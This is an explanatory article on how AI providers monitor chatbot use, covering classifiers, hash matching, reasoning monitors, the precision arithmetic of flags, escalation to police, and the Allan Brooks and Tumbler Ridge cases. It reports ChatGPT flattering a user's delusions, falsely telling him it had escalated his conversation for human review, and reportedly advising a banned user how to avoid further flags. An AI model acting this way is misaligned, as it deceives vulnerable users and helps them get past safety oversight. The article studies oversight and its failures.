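# Human oversight, moderation and audit of AI services: what is reviewed, by whom and how

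## What providers oversee and who does the reviewing

Human oversight of an AI service means that people check what the service does and what its users do with it, and can step in when something goes wrong. Most of these services run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to respond to what a user types. People use them directly through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. They also use them without noticing, when a shop or an employer passes their words to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Social media companies use related systems to moderate posts, and some insurers, hospitals and employers use them to prepare decisions about people.

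ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media. No company could pay people to read everything those users write, so software scans most of it and people read a small part. Google writes in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that people review "a subset" of chats, and Microsoft writes that people review "some" Copilot conversations, but neither gives a number. Much of the scanning is done by classifiers, automated systems that each score a message, file or account for one kind of violation. When the score passes a set threshold, the classifier flags the activity for action or review. Users can also flag a conversation by reporting it.

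### Four purposes of review

Companies review activity for safety, quality, fraud and compliance, and the purpose largely determines who does the reading and what they get to see.

Safety reviewers look for people who are planning harm or are in danger themselves. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers who examine the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They need this context because the same sentence can come from someone with a grudge or from a crime novelist.

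Quality review assesses the model's answers. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models. Cox found that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to rate real ChatGPT conversations, work that is separate from its safety checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Who wrote a message matters little for this kind of review, so a provider can unlink the chat from the account first. Google does this before it sends chats to outside contractors. Anthropic does it before anyone reviews chats for model improvement, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

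Users also have more say over quality review than over safety review. Gemini users who turn off "Keep activity" stop future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement, unless they send feedback. Google still keeps those chats for 72 hours, and people may read them to protect the company, its users and the public. Anthropic makes a similar exception for conversations that its safety classifiers flag. Microsoft tells Copilot users that they cannot opt out of human review, because investigations of suspected rule-breaking require it.

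Fraud review starts with the account and who is behind it. That may be a genuine customer, someone using a stolen card, one person with many accounts, or a competitor collecting answers to train its own model (distillation, which providers forbid). Most of the evidence is in sign-up details, payments and timing. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, describes comparing unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical use. Providers also look for users who defraud other people. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described investigators who search for people using its services for fraud or scams. This work is closer to safety review, because a scammer can hold a genuine account.

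Compliance work uses records to prove that a company followed a rule, often the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). This law on how online services handle illegal content requires them to publish regular counts of what they removed and restricted. The counts can differ from what happened. OpenAI counts a warning to a user under the heading for suspended service, as it explains in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, and one piece of content can appear several times if the company took several actions over it. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the official form does not always suit a service like Claude.ai. The totals show outsiders that a process ran and roughly how often, but not whether any particular decision was right.

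### What there is to examine

The most obvious material to review is the user's prompts and the model's outputs. Google says it also collects Gemini users' uploaded files and photos, recordings of spoken sessions, the model's intermediate "thinking steps", device identifiers, approximate location and subscription details. It may also collect call logs and contacts from people who use the mobile app. Reviewers read far less than Google collects, but Google says only that they see "some of the data". It keeps reviewed chats longer than other chats, for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

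Traffic patterns can reveal misuse that no single message would. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that used invented personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The accounts asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, strip hyperlinks from text and write code to automate logins on several social networks. A reviewer who saw only one of those requests would have had little reason to find it suspicious.

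Providers also examine their own reviewers. According to OpenAI's 2024 report, internal experts regularly check the work of the people who judge violations and give extra training where they find a pattern of mistakes. Other staff rate samples of the classifiers' output.

### Who does the work

Classifiers review by far the most material. Anthropic's are versions of Claude, each used to detect a particular kind of harm during the conversation, and together they have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They can steer the model's reply without human involvement or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it.

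Contracted reviewers work for outside firms and read large volumes of material, following written guidelines. In-house staff are fewer and more specialised. Anthropic's Safeguards team, which writes and enforces the usage rules, includes people from policy, enforcement, data science, engineering and threat intelligence, the study of hostile groups and their methods. Its investigators also look at social media and hacker forums where people trade ways to misuse Claude. Microsoft also lets outside research organisations review Copilot logs, for instance to study how people look for extremist content.

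Outside the provider, auditors examine a service against stated criteria, and regulators can demand information and impose fines. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, the designation brings a yearly outside audit and possible fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue. Police and other authorities can ask for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 146 government requests for the content of conversations and 620 for other account information between January and June 2026. A provider can also go to the police unasked, which is called a referral.

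The remaining reviewers work for the provider's business customers, and their position needs an example.

### Provider and deployer

An insurer might pay an AI lab for access to its model and use the model to read claims and recommend which to pay. The lab is the provider, the company that builds the system or offers it to others as a service. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A customer whose claim the insurer refuses may never learn that the lab was involved.

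The lab and the insurer can catch different problems. The lab may run its classifiers over the insurer's traffic and would notice an employee trying to write malware. It would not notice that the model had misread a hospital bill and recommended refusing a valid claim, because nothing in that exchange breaks the lab's rules and the lab doesn't have the policy or the patient's file to check it against. Only the insurer can catch that mistake, and only if someone there has enough time and information to check the recommendation and disagree with it.

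Providers ask deployers to do some of the oversight themselves. Anthropic advises business customers to restrict what their own users can ask and, as a more advanced measure, to set up an internal human review system. It also advises customers who use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, to turn on their own storage of prompts and answers so that they can evaluate them. A deployer that ignores this advice may have no reviewers and no record of how its service was used.

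### One message from start to finish

Suppose a man types into ChatGPT that he knows when his former boss leaves the office and wants to make him pay. Software scores the message above a threshold and flags it. The man may get a warning or no answer, which OpenAI lists as the typical responses. A trained reviewer reads the conversation around the flagged line and can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate it to more senior or specialised staff. Those staff assess the danger against structured criteria, and if they see an imminent and credible risk to someone else, OpenAI notifies the police. A colleague may later re-read the reviewer's decision as part of quality assurance, the systematic checking of a sample to measure and reduce errors. Other checks cover the man's account and any others he opens, since he could otherwise get around a ban with a new account.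 He can appeal, and the company may restore his access. If he had written to an insurer's claims assistant instead, an employee of the insurer might have been the only person able to stop whatever the model proposed. An outside auditor examines how the whole arrangement works and may never see his message. Probably nobody would have read the message if the classifier had given it a low score, or if he had sent it through a business customer with a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them.

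### How often a flag is right

Such a classifier exists to catch people like the man with the grudge, but it may well also flag a novelist who asks for help with the same scene. Her chapter is then a false positive, a harmless item that the system flagged or punished as a violation. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, and when it is low, reviewers spend much of their time on harmless material. Recall is the share of real violations that get flagged, and when it is low, the system misses many real threats. A provider can usually trade one for the other by changing the threshold for flagging, since a lower threshold catches more real threats but also flags more fiction.

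How bad the trade-off is depends on the base rate, the share of all activity that is actually of the kind being looked for. Almost nobody who uses a chatbot is planning an attack, so a classifier that wrongly flags only a tiny share of harmless messages can still produce flags that are mostly mistakes. This is the main reason to have a person review a flag before it leads to any serious consequence.

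Providers say little about how their systems score on these measures. OpenAI reported that a new version of its moderation model, released in September 2024, did 42% better on an internal test that combines precision and recall into a single figure. Violations may be more or less common in live traffic than in the test set, so the figure does not show what share of the flags sent to reviewers were correct. Recall is harder to measure than precision. A company can estimate precision by having people read a sample of the flagged items, but to estimate recall it must also account for the violations it missed, which are scattered through everything nobody reviewed.

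### What a claim of human oversight leaves open

In its 2025 letter on the DSA, OpenAI covers its use of automation in two sentences and provides fuller data in separate templates. In the second sentence, it says that "human oversight and safeguards" supplement the automated systems. That phrase could describe several quite different arrangements, some of which appear in OpenAI's own documents.

In 2024, when OpenAI's classifiers found a possible image of child sexual abuse, the company took it down temporarily and a moderator reviewed it to decide whether it was illegal. If it was, OpenAI removed it permanently and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the centre in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, which is few enough for people to review. For repeated misuse, trained staff typically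 judged the individual violations, while software kept the tally and sent the warnings. OpenAI listed this process, which could end in the loss of an account, under automated action.

OpenAI's statements differ on whether people review everything its systems flag. On 28 April 2026 it wrote that trained personnel assess an account or conversation when its systems flag it. Six days later, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* said that its team "may review flagged content". The weaker version is more plausible, since a system can issue a warning or block a reply without anyone reading the conversation.

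Anthropic's numbers are larger still. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 650 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Many of those accounts may have been fake sign-ups with no conversation worth reading, and readers cannot tell from the published total how many of the bans a person decided. A company's claim that its service has human oversight therefore leaves open what a person looked at and whether that person could change the result.

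## How automated systems select what people review

Software picks out most of the conversations that human reviewers read. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among its automated tools, and it also follows up reports from users. Companies can also look for patterns across an account and draw random samples. These methods use different evidence, so a conversation that one method misses may still reach a reviewer through another.

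### Matching files against known images

The most dependable method detects images of child sexual abuse, and it works because child-protection organisations have catalogued so many of them. Software turns each uploaded image into a hash, a short code that identifies it, and checks it against a database of hashes of images that people have already confirmed as illegal. Many systems use a type of hash that barely changes when someone resizes or compresses the image.

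According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, OpenAI compares uploads with material flagged by its own child safety team and with a library vetted by Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection software. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI said it also checks image uploads on all its products against hashes from Take It Down, a service for people who want to stop the spread of intimate images taken when they were under 18. Business customers that meet strict requirements can get an exemption. Anthropic runs its matching on "first-party products", which presumably excludes Claude when another company, such as Amazon, sells access to it.

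A hash match is strong evidence, because someone has already judged the picture. But matching can't recognise a photograph that nobody has catalogued, and it is no use for text. Image generators make this problem worse, since they can make a new picture for every request. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, mentions a separate hash list for AI-generated abuse images, but it only helps against pictures that have already been found.

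Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Hash matching, which finds known material, produced 12,614 of them (84%), and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

These numbers reflect the detection tools more than the abuse. New images may be rarer than old ones among Claude's users, or the classifier may miss more of them. Report totals can also exceed the number of offenders. In its child-safety report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI explained that several reports can concern the same user or file, and that its total includes supplementary reports.

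### Specialised classifiers

Detecting a new image, or a threat in a text message, requires a tool that can judge content it has not seen before. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), companies traditionally build such a tool, called a classifier, by having people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, then training it to tell the two groups apart. The classifier has to infer the policy from the examples because it never receives the text, so when the company changes the policy, staff must retrain it, often with new examples.

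A trained classifier is fast and cheap enough to run on a very large volume of messages. It is weakest on material unlike its training examples, such as a new slang term for a drug. Its score can determine the order of review as well as trigger a flag. For example, Google offers other companies a tool that gives each image a review priority, so that staff can start with the pictures most likely to show abuse.

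Some newer classifiers take as input the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company added these "activation classifiers" for GPT-5.6 to detect hacking. Rewording a request may fool a classifier that uses only the text, but it may change the internal numbers less than it changes the wording.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI also uses a slower checker called Safety Reasoner. This language model receives the written policy together with the content, works out how the policy applies, and returns a judgement with its reasoning. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it when it agreed with human experts. Staff can change what it looks for by editing the policy, which takes less time than retraining a classifier. It can also take in much more context, which helps with cases like the novelist's violent scene, where the meaning depends on what surrounds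 it.

The drawback is that safety reasoning uses a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches, according to OpenAI. The company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first. For biology and self-harm, these pick out everything that might belong to the subject, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they pass on.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the safety report for a 2025 version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks online, gives rare figures for a two-stage system. A topic classifier first picked out conversations about biology. OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 95% of them. In testing it caught 96%, and 74% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. A reasoning model then decided whether a response gave dangerous help. It caught 84% of the dangerous responses, and 65% of the responses it flagged were dangerous.

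Both figures for the reasoning model come from a deliberately hard test. OpenAI filled it with borderline cases and attacks that had got past an earlier version, and biology experts labelled every example. The model would probably catch a larger share of ordinary attempts. OpenAI says it preferred to catch more dangerous exchanges, even if that meant sometimes blocking safe ones.

Other measurements suggest that language models are decent but far from perfect moderators. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares Safety Reasoner with two smaller models that OpenAI released for anyone to use, and with general-purpose models. The main measure was F1, an average of precision and recall that falls sharply if either is low. All the models scored between 79% and 83% on a set of moderation examples from 2022, and between 76%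 and 81% on a public collection of chatbot queries.

The models did much worse when they had to apply several policies at once. Safety Reasoner labelled 52% of the examples correctly under every policy, the two released models 46% and 44%, and the general-purpose models between 32% and 43%. This scoring is harsh, because an example counts as wrong if the model gets even one policy wrong, but it is closer to the real job, in which a single message may be harassment, a threat and a privacy violation. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

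OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform a model that reasons from the policy. The reasoning model is more useful when the rules change often or examples are scarce. OpenAI warns that the reasoning model's explanations can refer to rules that are not in the policy, so reviewers should be careful with them.

### Blocklists, accounts, user reports and random samples

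A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as web addresses or phrases. Anthropic and the outside company that supplies its search results use lists of addresses to block pages with illegal or prohibited content. Blocklists are quick and predictable, but they catch only what somebody has listed, so a site that moves to a new address gets through.

Account-level checks combine evidence over time. OpenAI says in its 2026 safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* that an account with enough flags for hacking-related content gets a deeper analysis by software and, in some cases, by a person. This is useful because a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw, and their later requests may distinguish them. OpenAI still expects to flag some important and legitimate work, and runs a separate access programme for people who defend computer systems.

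Someone who spreads requests over many accounts can stay below the limit on each, which is one reason providers also look for signs that accounts belong together. Conversely, thousands of people may use a service through one business customer's account. OpenAI lets business customers attach an optional identifier to each user's traffic, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

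User reports can alert a company to problems that no one there foresaw. The person reporting picks a category, but a reviewer may decide that the content breaks a different rule or none. In its 2025 EU letter, OpenAI says that it acts on the category its review arrives at and closes the report if it finds no violation. Reports suit social networks, where strangers see each other's posts. They are less useful for detecting misuse of chatbots, because a conversation usually has only one human in it, and users planning a crime will not report themselves.

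Random sampling doesn't depend on suspicion, so it can find things that every other method has missed. It is also the basis for estimating how much a system misses. But it is nearly useless for finding particular dangerous people, because almost everything in a random sample is harmless.

### Blocking in real time and checking afterwards

Some of these checks can stop a response before the user sees it. In ChatGPT Agent, the topic classifier and the reasoning model scanned all traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's requests to outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner in a similar way on images and on videos from its generator Sora 2, checking them step by step during generation.

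A real-time check has to be fast, and the user notices its mistakes, as when a biologist with a legitimate question gets no answer. Checks that run afterwards can take longer, use more of the conversation and involve people, but by then the user may already have what he asked for. OpenAI sometimes compromises by running Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait but the company can still step in if the system detects something unsafe.

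The choice also depends on what data the company may keep. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI blocked high-risk hacking content message by message for customers who had zero data retention and had not joined the access programme for defenders. On services where it could store conversations, it relied on monitoring use and acting against malicious accounts later. Manual review was possible only on those services.

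Blocking works best when the harm lies in the answer, as with instructions for making a pathogen. It does much less when the danger comes from the person using the chatbot, because a filter can change only what the chatbot writes. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), an article for Fortune, describes the death of Alex Taylor, who had schizoaffective disorder and had come to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In April 2025 he told the chatbot that he planned to "spill blood". Its first replies seemed to encourage him, but then its safety filters activated and it urged him to get help. His father called the police that day after an altercation, and officers shot Taylor dead when he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

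### Why most flags can be wrong

Three numbers determine how many flags a person would have to read: the base rate π, the recall r and the false positive rate f, which is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. Out of all conversations, the correct flags make up a share πr and the mistaken flags a share (1 − π)f. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

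precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are real threats, so π is 0.001%. A classifier that catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would flag 90 real threats and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Reading all the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 841 hours, or about 105 people working eight-hour shifts.

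Harmless conversations outnumber threats by about 100,000 to one. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in every 111,000 harmless conversations, instead of one in every 1,000.

Even so, reviewing flagged conversations is far more effective than reviewing random ones. If the same reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, they would spend almost as many hours and find a real threat about once every ten days.

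A second model, such as one that reasons over the whole conversation, can then examine everything the classifier flagged. If it keeps 80% of the correct flags and 2% of the mistaken ones, 72 real threats and 200 harmless conversations remain. Reading these 272 cases takes reviewers 23 hours, or about one working day for three people. About 26% of the cases are now real threats.

But 28 of the 100 threats never reach a person, because the classifier misses 10 and the second model discards another 18. Reviewers can't recover these, however careful they are, because they don't know those conversations exist.

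Real systems may do worse than this at the second step, because the harmless conversations that the classifier flagged are the ones that look most like threats. The two models may also make the same mistakes if a company trained them on similar examples.

The formula also explains why precision in a published test may not carry over to live use. OpenAI's biology monitor had 65% precision in a test with many dangerous examples. OpenAI did not publish their share, but if it was one in five, the monitor wrongly flagged about 11% of the acceptable examples. With the same error rates and one dangerous exchange in every 1,000, its precision would fall below 1%. Ordinary biology questions are easier to judge than those in the test, so precision in live use would probably be higher than that, but 65% would be a poor estimate of it.

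### What the threshold changes

The table continues the invented example at three thresholds, with only the first classifier in place.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Flags a day | Share correct | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.5% | 50,095 | 0.2% | 4,175 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 10,090 | 0.9% | 841 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 1,070 | 6.5% | 89 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches five more threats a day but requires more than 3,300 extra hours of reading a day, or about 667 hours for each additional threat. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one saves 752 hours a day but misses 20 more threats a day. The choice has no technical answer because it depends on how bad a missed threat would be, how many reviewers the company will pay for and how many harmless conversations it will let them read.

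A second model makes a low threshold much more practical. With the same second model as before, the low setting would send reviewers 1,076 cases, which would take about 90 hours to read, and 76 real threats would reach them instead of 72. This is presumably why OpenAI wants high recall from its small classifiers. When a topic classifier wrongly passes on a conversation about gardening, a more careful model examines it next, which takes only a little computing time.

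The harm from a false positive also depends on what the flag does. If it only sends a conversation to a reviewer, the user loses some privacy and the reviewer spends five minutes on it. If it blocks an answer or closes an account, the harm to the user is much greater. A company can reasonably set one threshold for review and a stricter one for automatic punishment.

### Single messages and whole conversations

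A classifier that scores each message separately can misjudge a message because its meaning often depends on what came before. "How long would that take to work?" is harmless after a question about bread dough but alarming after one about poison. Some harms also develop slowly. In OpenAI's analysis of biological weapons, an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, and no single request would necessarily look decisive.

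Delusions can build up in the same gradual way. *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a pattern that researchers found in real transcripts. A user puts forward a grandiose or paranoid idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the exchange escalates because the chatbot never pushes back as a friend or therapist would. Many of its replies would look like friendly encouragement if a reviewer saw them in isolation.

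If a system flags a conversation whenever any one message scores too high, longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its mistakes fall at random. A conversation of 10 messages then has a 1% chance of a false flag, rising to 63% for a conversation of 1,000 messages. The heaviest users' conversations would fill the review queue whether or not anything was wrong.

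For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built 25 automatic classifiers for emotional signs in conversations. Five of them checked whole conversations for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. If one of these found something, narrower classifiers checked particular messages, with the earlier messages as context, for signs such as the chatbot using a pet name for the user. The researchers counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was positive. They warned that this could produce too many positives in long conversations, and ran a separate analysis to adjust for this bias.

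Researchers studying real ChatGPT use had a model assess each conversation in one go. It made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, and no person read any of the conversations. The classifiers worked only on English, and the team had validated each one on a small set of examples, so they treated the results as a description of general patterns and not as precise judgements about individuals. Most of the classifiers flagged spoken conversations 3 to 10 times as often as typed ones, so a company that used one threshold for both would send reviewers a much larger share of the spoken ones.

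Another way to handle a whole conversation is to assess it several times. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a language model as a judge of whether a user was forming an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. The judge assessed the full dialogue five times, and the researchers compared three rules for how many of the five verdicts were needed to flag it. Requiring all five to agree works like a high threshold. The method sometimes flagged a dialogue from the user's first message. The test used only 30 dialogues, all written by another AI model, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would be wrong with real people.

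### The Allan Brooks transcripts

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced through ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. He spent about 300 hours in the conversation over roughly three weeks, and stopped believing this with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words, longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*).

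Adler ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and publicly released. In *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, written for the news site Futurism, Landymore reported that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness". Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the tools to detect what was happening but had not connected the signal to the rest of its safety process.

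He has a good case, since OpenAI's researchers had already run classifiers of this kind on millions of conversations. The percentages are shares of messages, so a long conversation doesn't inflate them as it would a count of flagged conversations. But ChatGPT agrees with people a great deal, and without the same figures for ordinary users it is hard to know how much Brooks would have stood out or how many harmless conversations would have scored as high. A system that flagged all of those would have had the precision problem again. OpenAI could have tested for this, and a pattern this strong over 300 hours seems reasonable to send to a person.

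Once Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he doubted this, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic alert and that it had raised another manually. Hours later it told him that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

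ChatGPT had made this up. It could not send a conversation to a reviewer, and it had no way of knowing whether an automatic system had flagged one. The claims were so insistent that Adler, who knew how the systems worked, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had added the feature, and the company confirmed that it had not. A false promise like this can itself do harm, because a user who thinks help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

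Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" on him. After an automated screening message, he got instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote back asking for the trust and safety team, and got a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes. He then sent files of excerpts, and the reply again did not address what he had reported. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. It also announced changes to better detect such distress. In the statement Nolan quotes, OpenAI does not mention the support team, which had not passed Brooks's report or his several follow-ups to anyone who could act.

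## How people review flagged conversations and decide on escalation

Allan Brooks's complaint went to a support desk that could do nothing with it. Conversations that software flags for violence go instead to people who can ban the user or call the police. OpenAI described how these reviewers work in a post on 28 April 2026. A school shooting in Canada eleven weeks earlier had shown how such a procedure can fail.

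### From the flag to the police

Trained reviewers read flagged conversations in context. They work in secure systems, see limited user information and must follow confidentiality rules. They decide whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether the user might commit violence. One answer can be yes and the other no, since one person may ask for bomb instructions out of curiosity, and another may frighten a reviewer without asking for anything forbidden.

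A reviewer can dismiss a case, give it a low priority, escalate it or ban the user. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to detect new ones. In most bans for violence, the company makes clear to the user that their behavior was unacceptable and tells nobody else.

Escalation is for the few cases with signs of serious real-world harm. Staff investigate these in more depth and rate the risk against structured criteria, presumably a fixed set of questions for every case, which the post does not include. A referral requires an imminent and credible risk to others, but the user need not have revealed all three of the target, means and timing of a planned attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

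A target, a time and a weapon are a poor guide on their own to whether someone intends violence. A novelist may mention all three and be harmless, while a man who knows when his former boss leaves the office may be a threat even if he mentions no weapon. The reviewer has to judge whether the person means it, which is hard because they have only the text and usually don't know who the person is.

OpenAI's stated policy on notifying the police has become firmer. In August 2025 it wrote that a small team reviewed threats to others and that it "may" refer those involving imminent, serious physical harm to the police (quoted in Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*, Futurism). By April 2026 the wording was "we notify law enforcement".

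The people who read a flagged conversation may not be the ones who decide whether to escalate it. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, gave evidence in November 2026 to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls at a dance class in 2024. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a summary of the hearing, he said experts on the legal team make the judgement calls about referral. This division seems to have mattered a great deal in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

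### The flag in June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the account and passed it to staff. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. The Wall Street Journal reported the debate, citing anonymous sources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

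Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, confirming that reviewers had considered both whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". A spokeswoman had given the Journal a slightly different test, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The difference could change the outcome in a case like this one, because someone who describes shootings at length without making arrangements may pose a risk without showing any planning.

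On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then drove to the local secondary school, killed five pupils and a member of staff, and shot herself. About 25 other people were injured. The public learned of the June ban eleven days after the shootings, from the Journal and reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

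The attack came eight months after the flag, so the managers may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. The weakness was in the rule as much as in their judgement, because a test of imminence excludes people who are months away from acting, whom the police would have the most time to stop.

The reviewers also saw only some of the relevant facts. Van Rootselaar had a history of behavioural problems and psychiatric hospitalisations, and had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. A company that reads one chat account has little chance of connecting these facts. The police would have had a better chance, though nobody knows what they would have found or done in June 2025.

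### The second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public.

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) gives the fullest description of what happened there, drawing on parts of the chat history and on anonymous sources. According to the magazine, Van Rootselaar switched accounts quickly and soon got advice from ChatGPT on how to avoid another flag. In the months before the attack, she talked with the chatbot about firearms, explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings. It sometimes refused a request and then answered when she tried again. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine's questions.

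If this account is right, the second failure was at least as serious as the first. In June a person had read the conversations and made a decision, however mistaken. For months afterwards, as far as is known, nobody at OpenAI connected the new conversations with the old warning. OpenAI had closed the one account it knew to be dangerous but made no referral, so the user could start again with a clean record.

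O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders, regular checks on the thresholds that the automated systems use for violence, and a direct contact at the company for the Canadian police. Several months before the letter, OpenAI had already worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts to make its referral criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

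This important admission raises two difficulties. The new test still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, yet it would cover a user who attacked eight months later. Either "imminent" now has a looser meaning, or assessors may infer it from less evidence. It is also unclear from the letter whether anyone reviewed the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the stricter rule. If the new criteria were in force before February, reviewing old bans might have brought Van Rootselaar's name to the police in time.

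### The lawsuits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 for not alerting the police. OpenAI's blog post of 28 April did not mention Tumbler Ridge. Harrison Dupré pointed out in Futurism's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that it appeared the day before seven lawsuits by victims' families became public. The families' lawyers claim that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*. They also claim that the company tells banned users how to get back onto the service.

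Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits in early September. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

On 21 September the province and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that the review team recommended a referral to the RCMP, Canada's national police, and that the company's leaders refused. The complaint reads, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested these allegations. The week before, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records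 are. A Canadian court would probably award much smaller damages.

The claim about one telephone call is plausible but unproven. In October the FBI arrested a person in Washington State for allegedly conspiring with Van Rootselaar in the six months before the attack, mostly in private messages on Discord. The accused has pleaded not guilty. Police who visited the family in June could not have found messages from the autumn, though they might have found them later if they had kept a file open.

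OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the chat history and fought in court to keep it sealed. On 3 December a judge ordered its release, with narrow redactions for material such as guidance on weapons. OpenAI had cited the province's privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the province nor the RCMP had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Outsiders should now be able to compare much of what the reviewers saw with the decision they made, which is rare in moderation cases.

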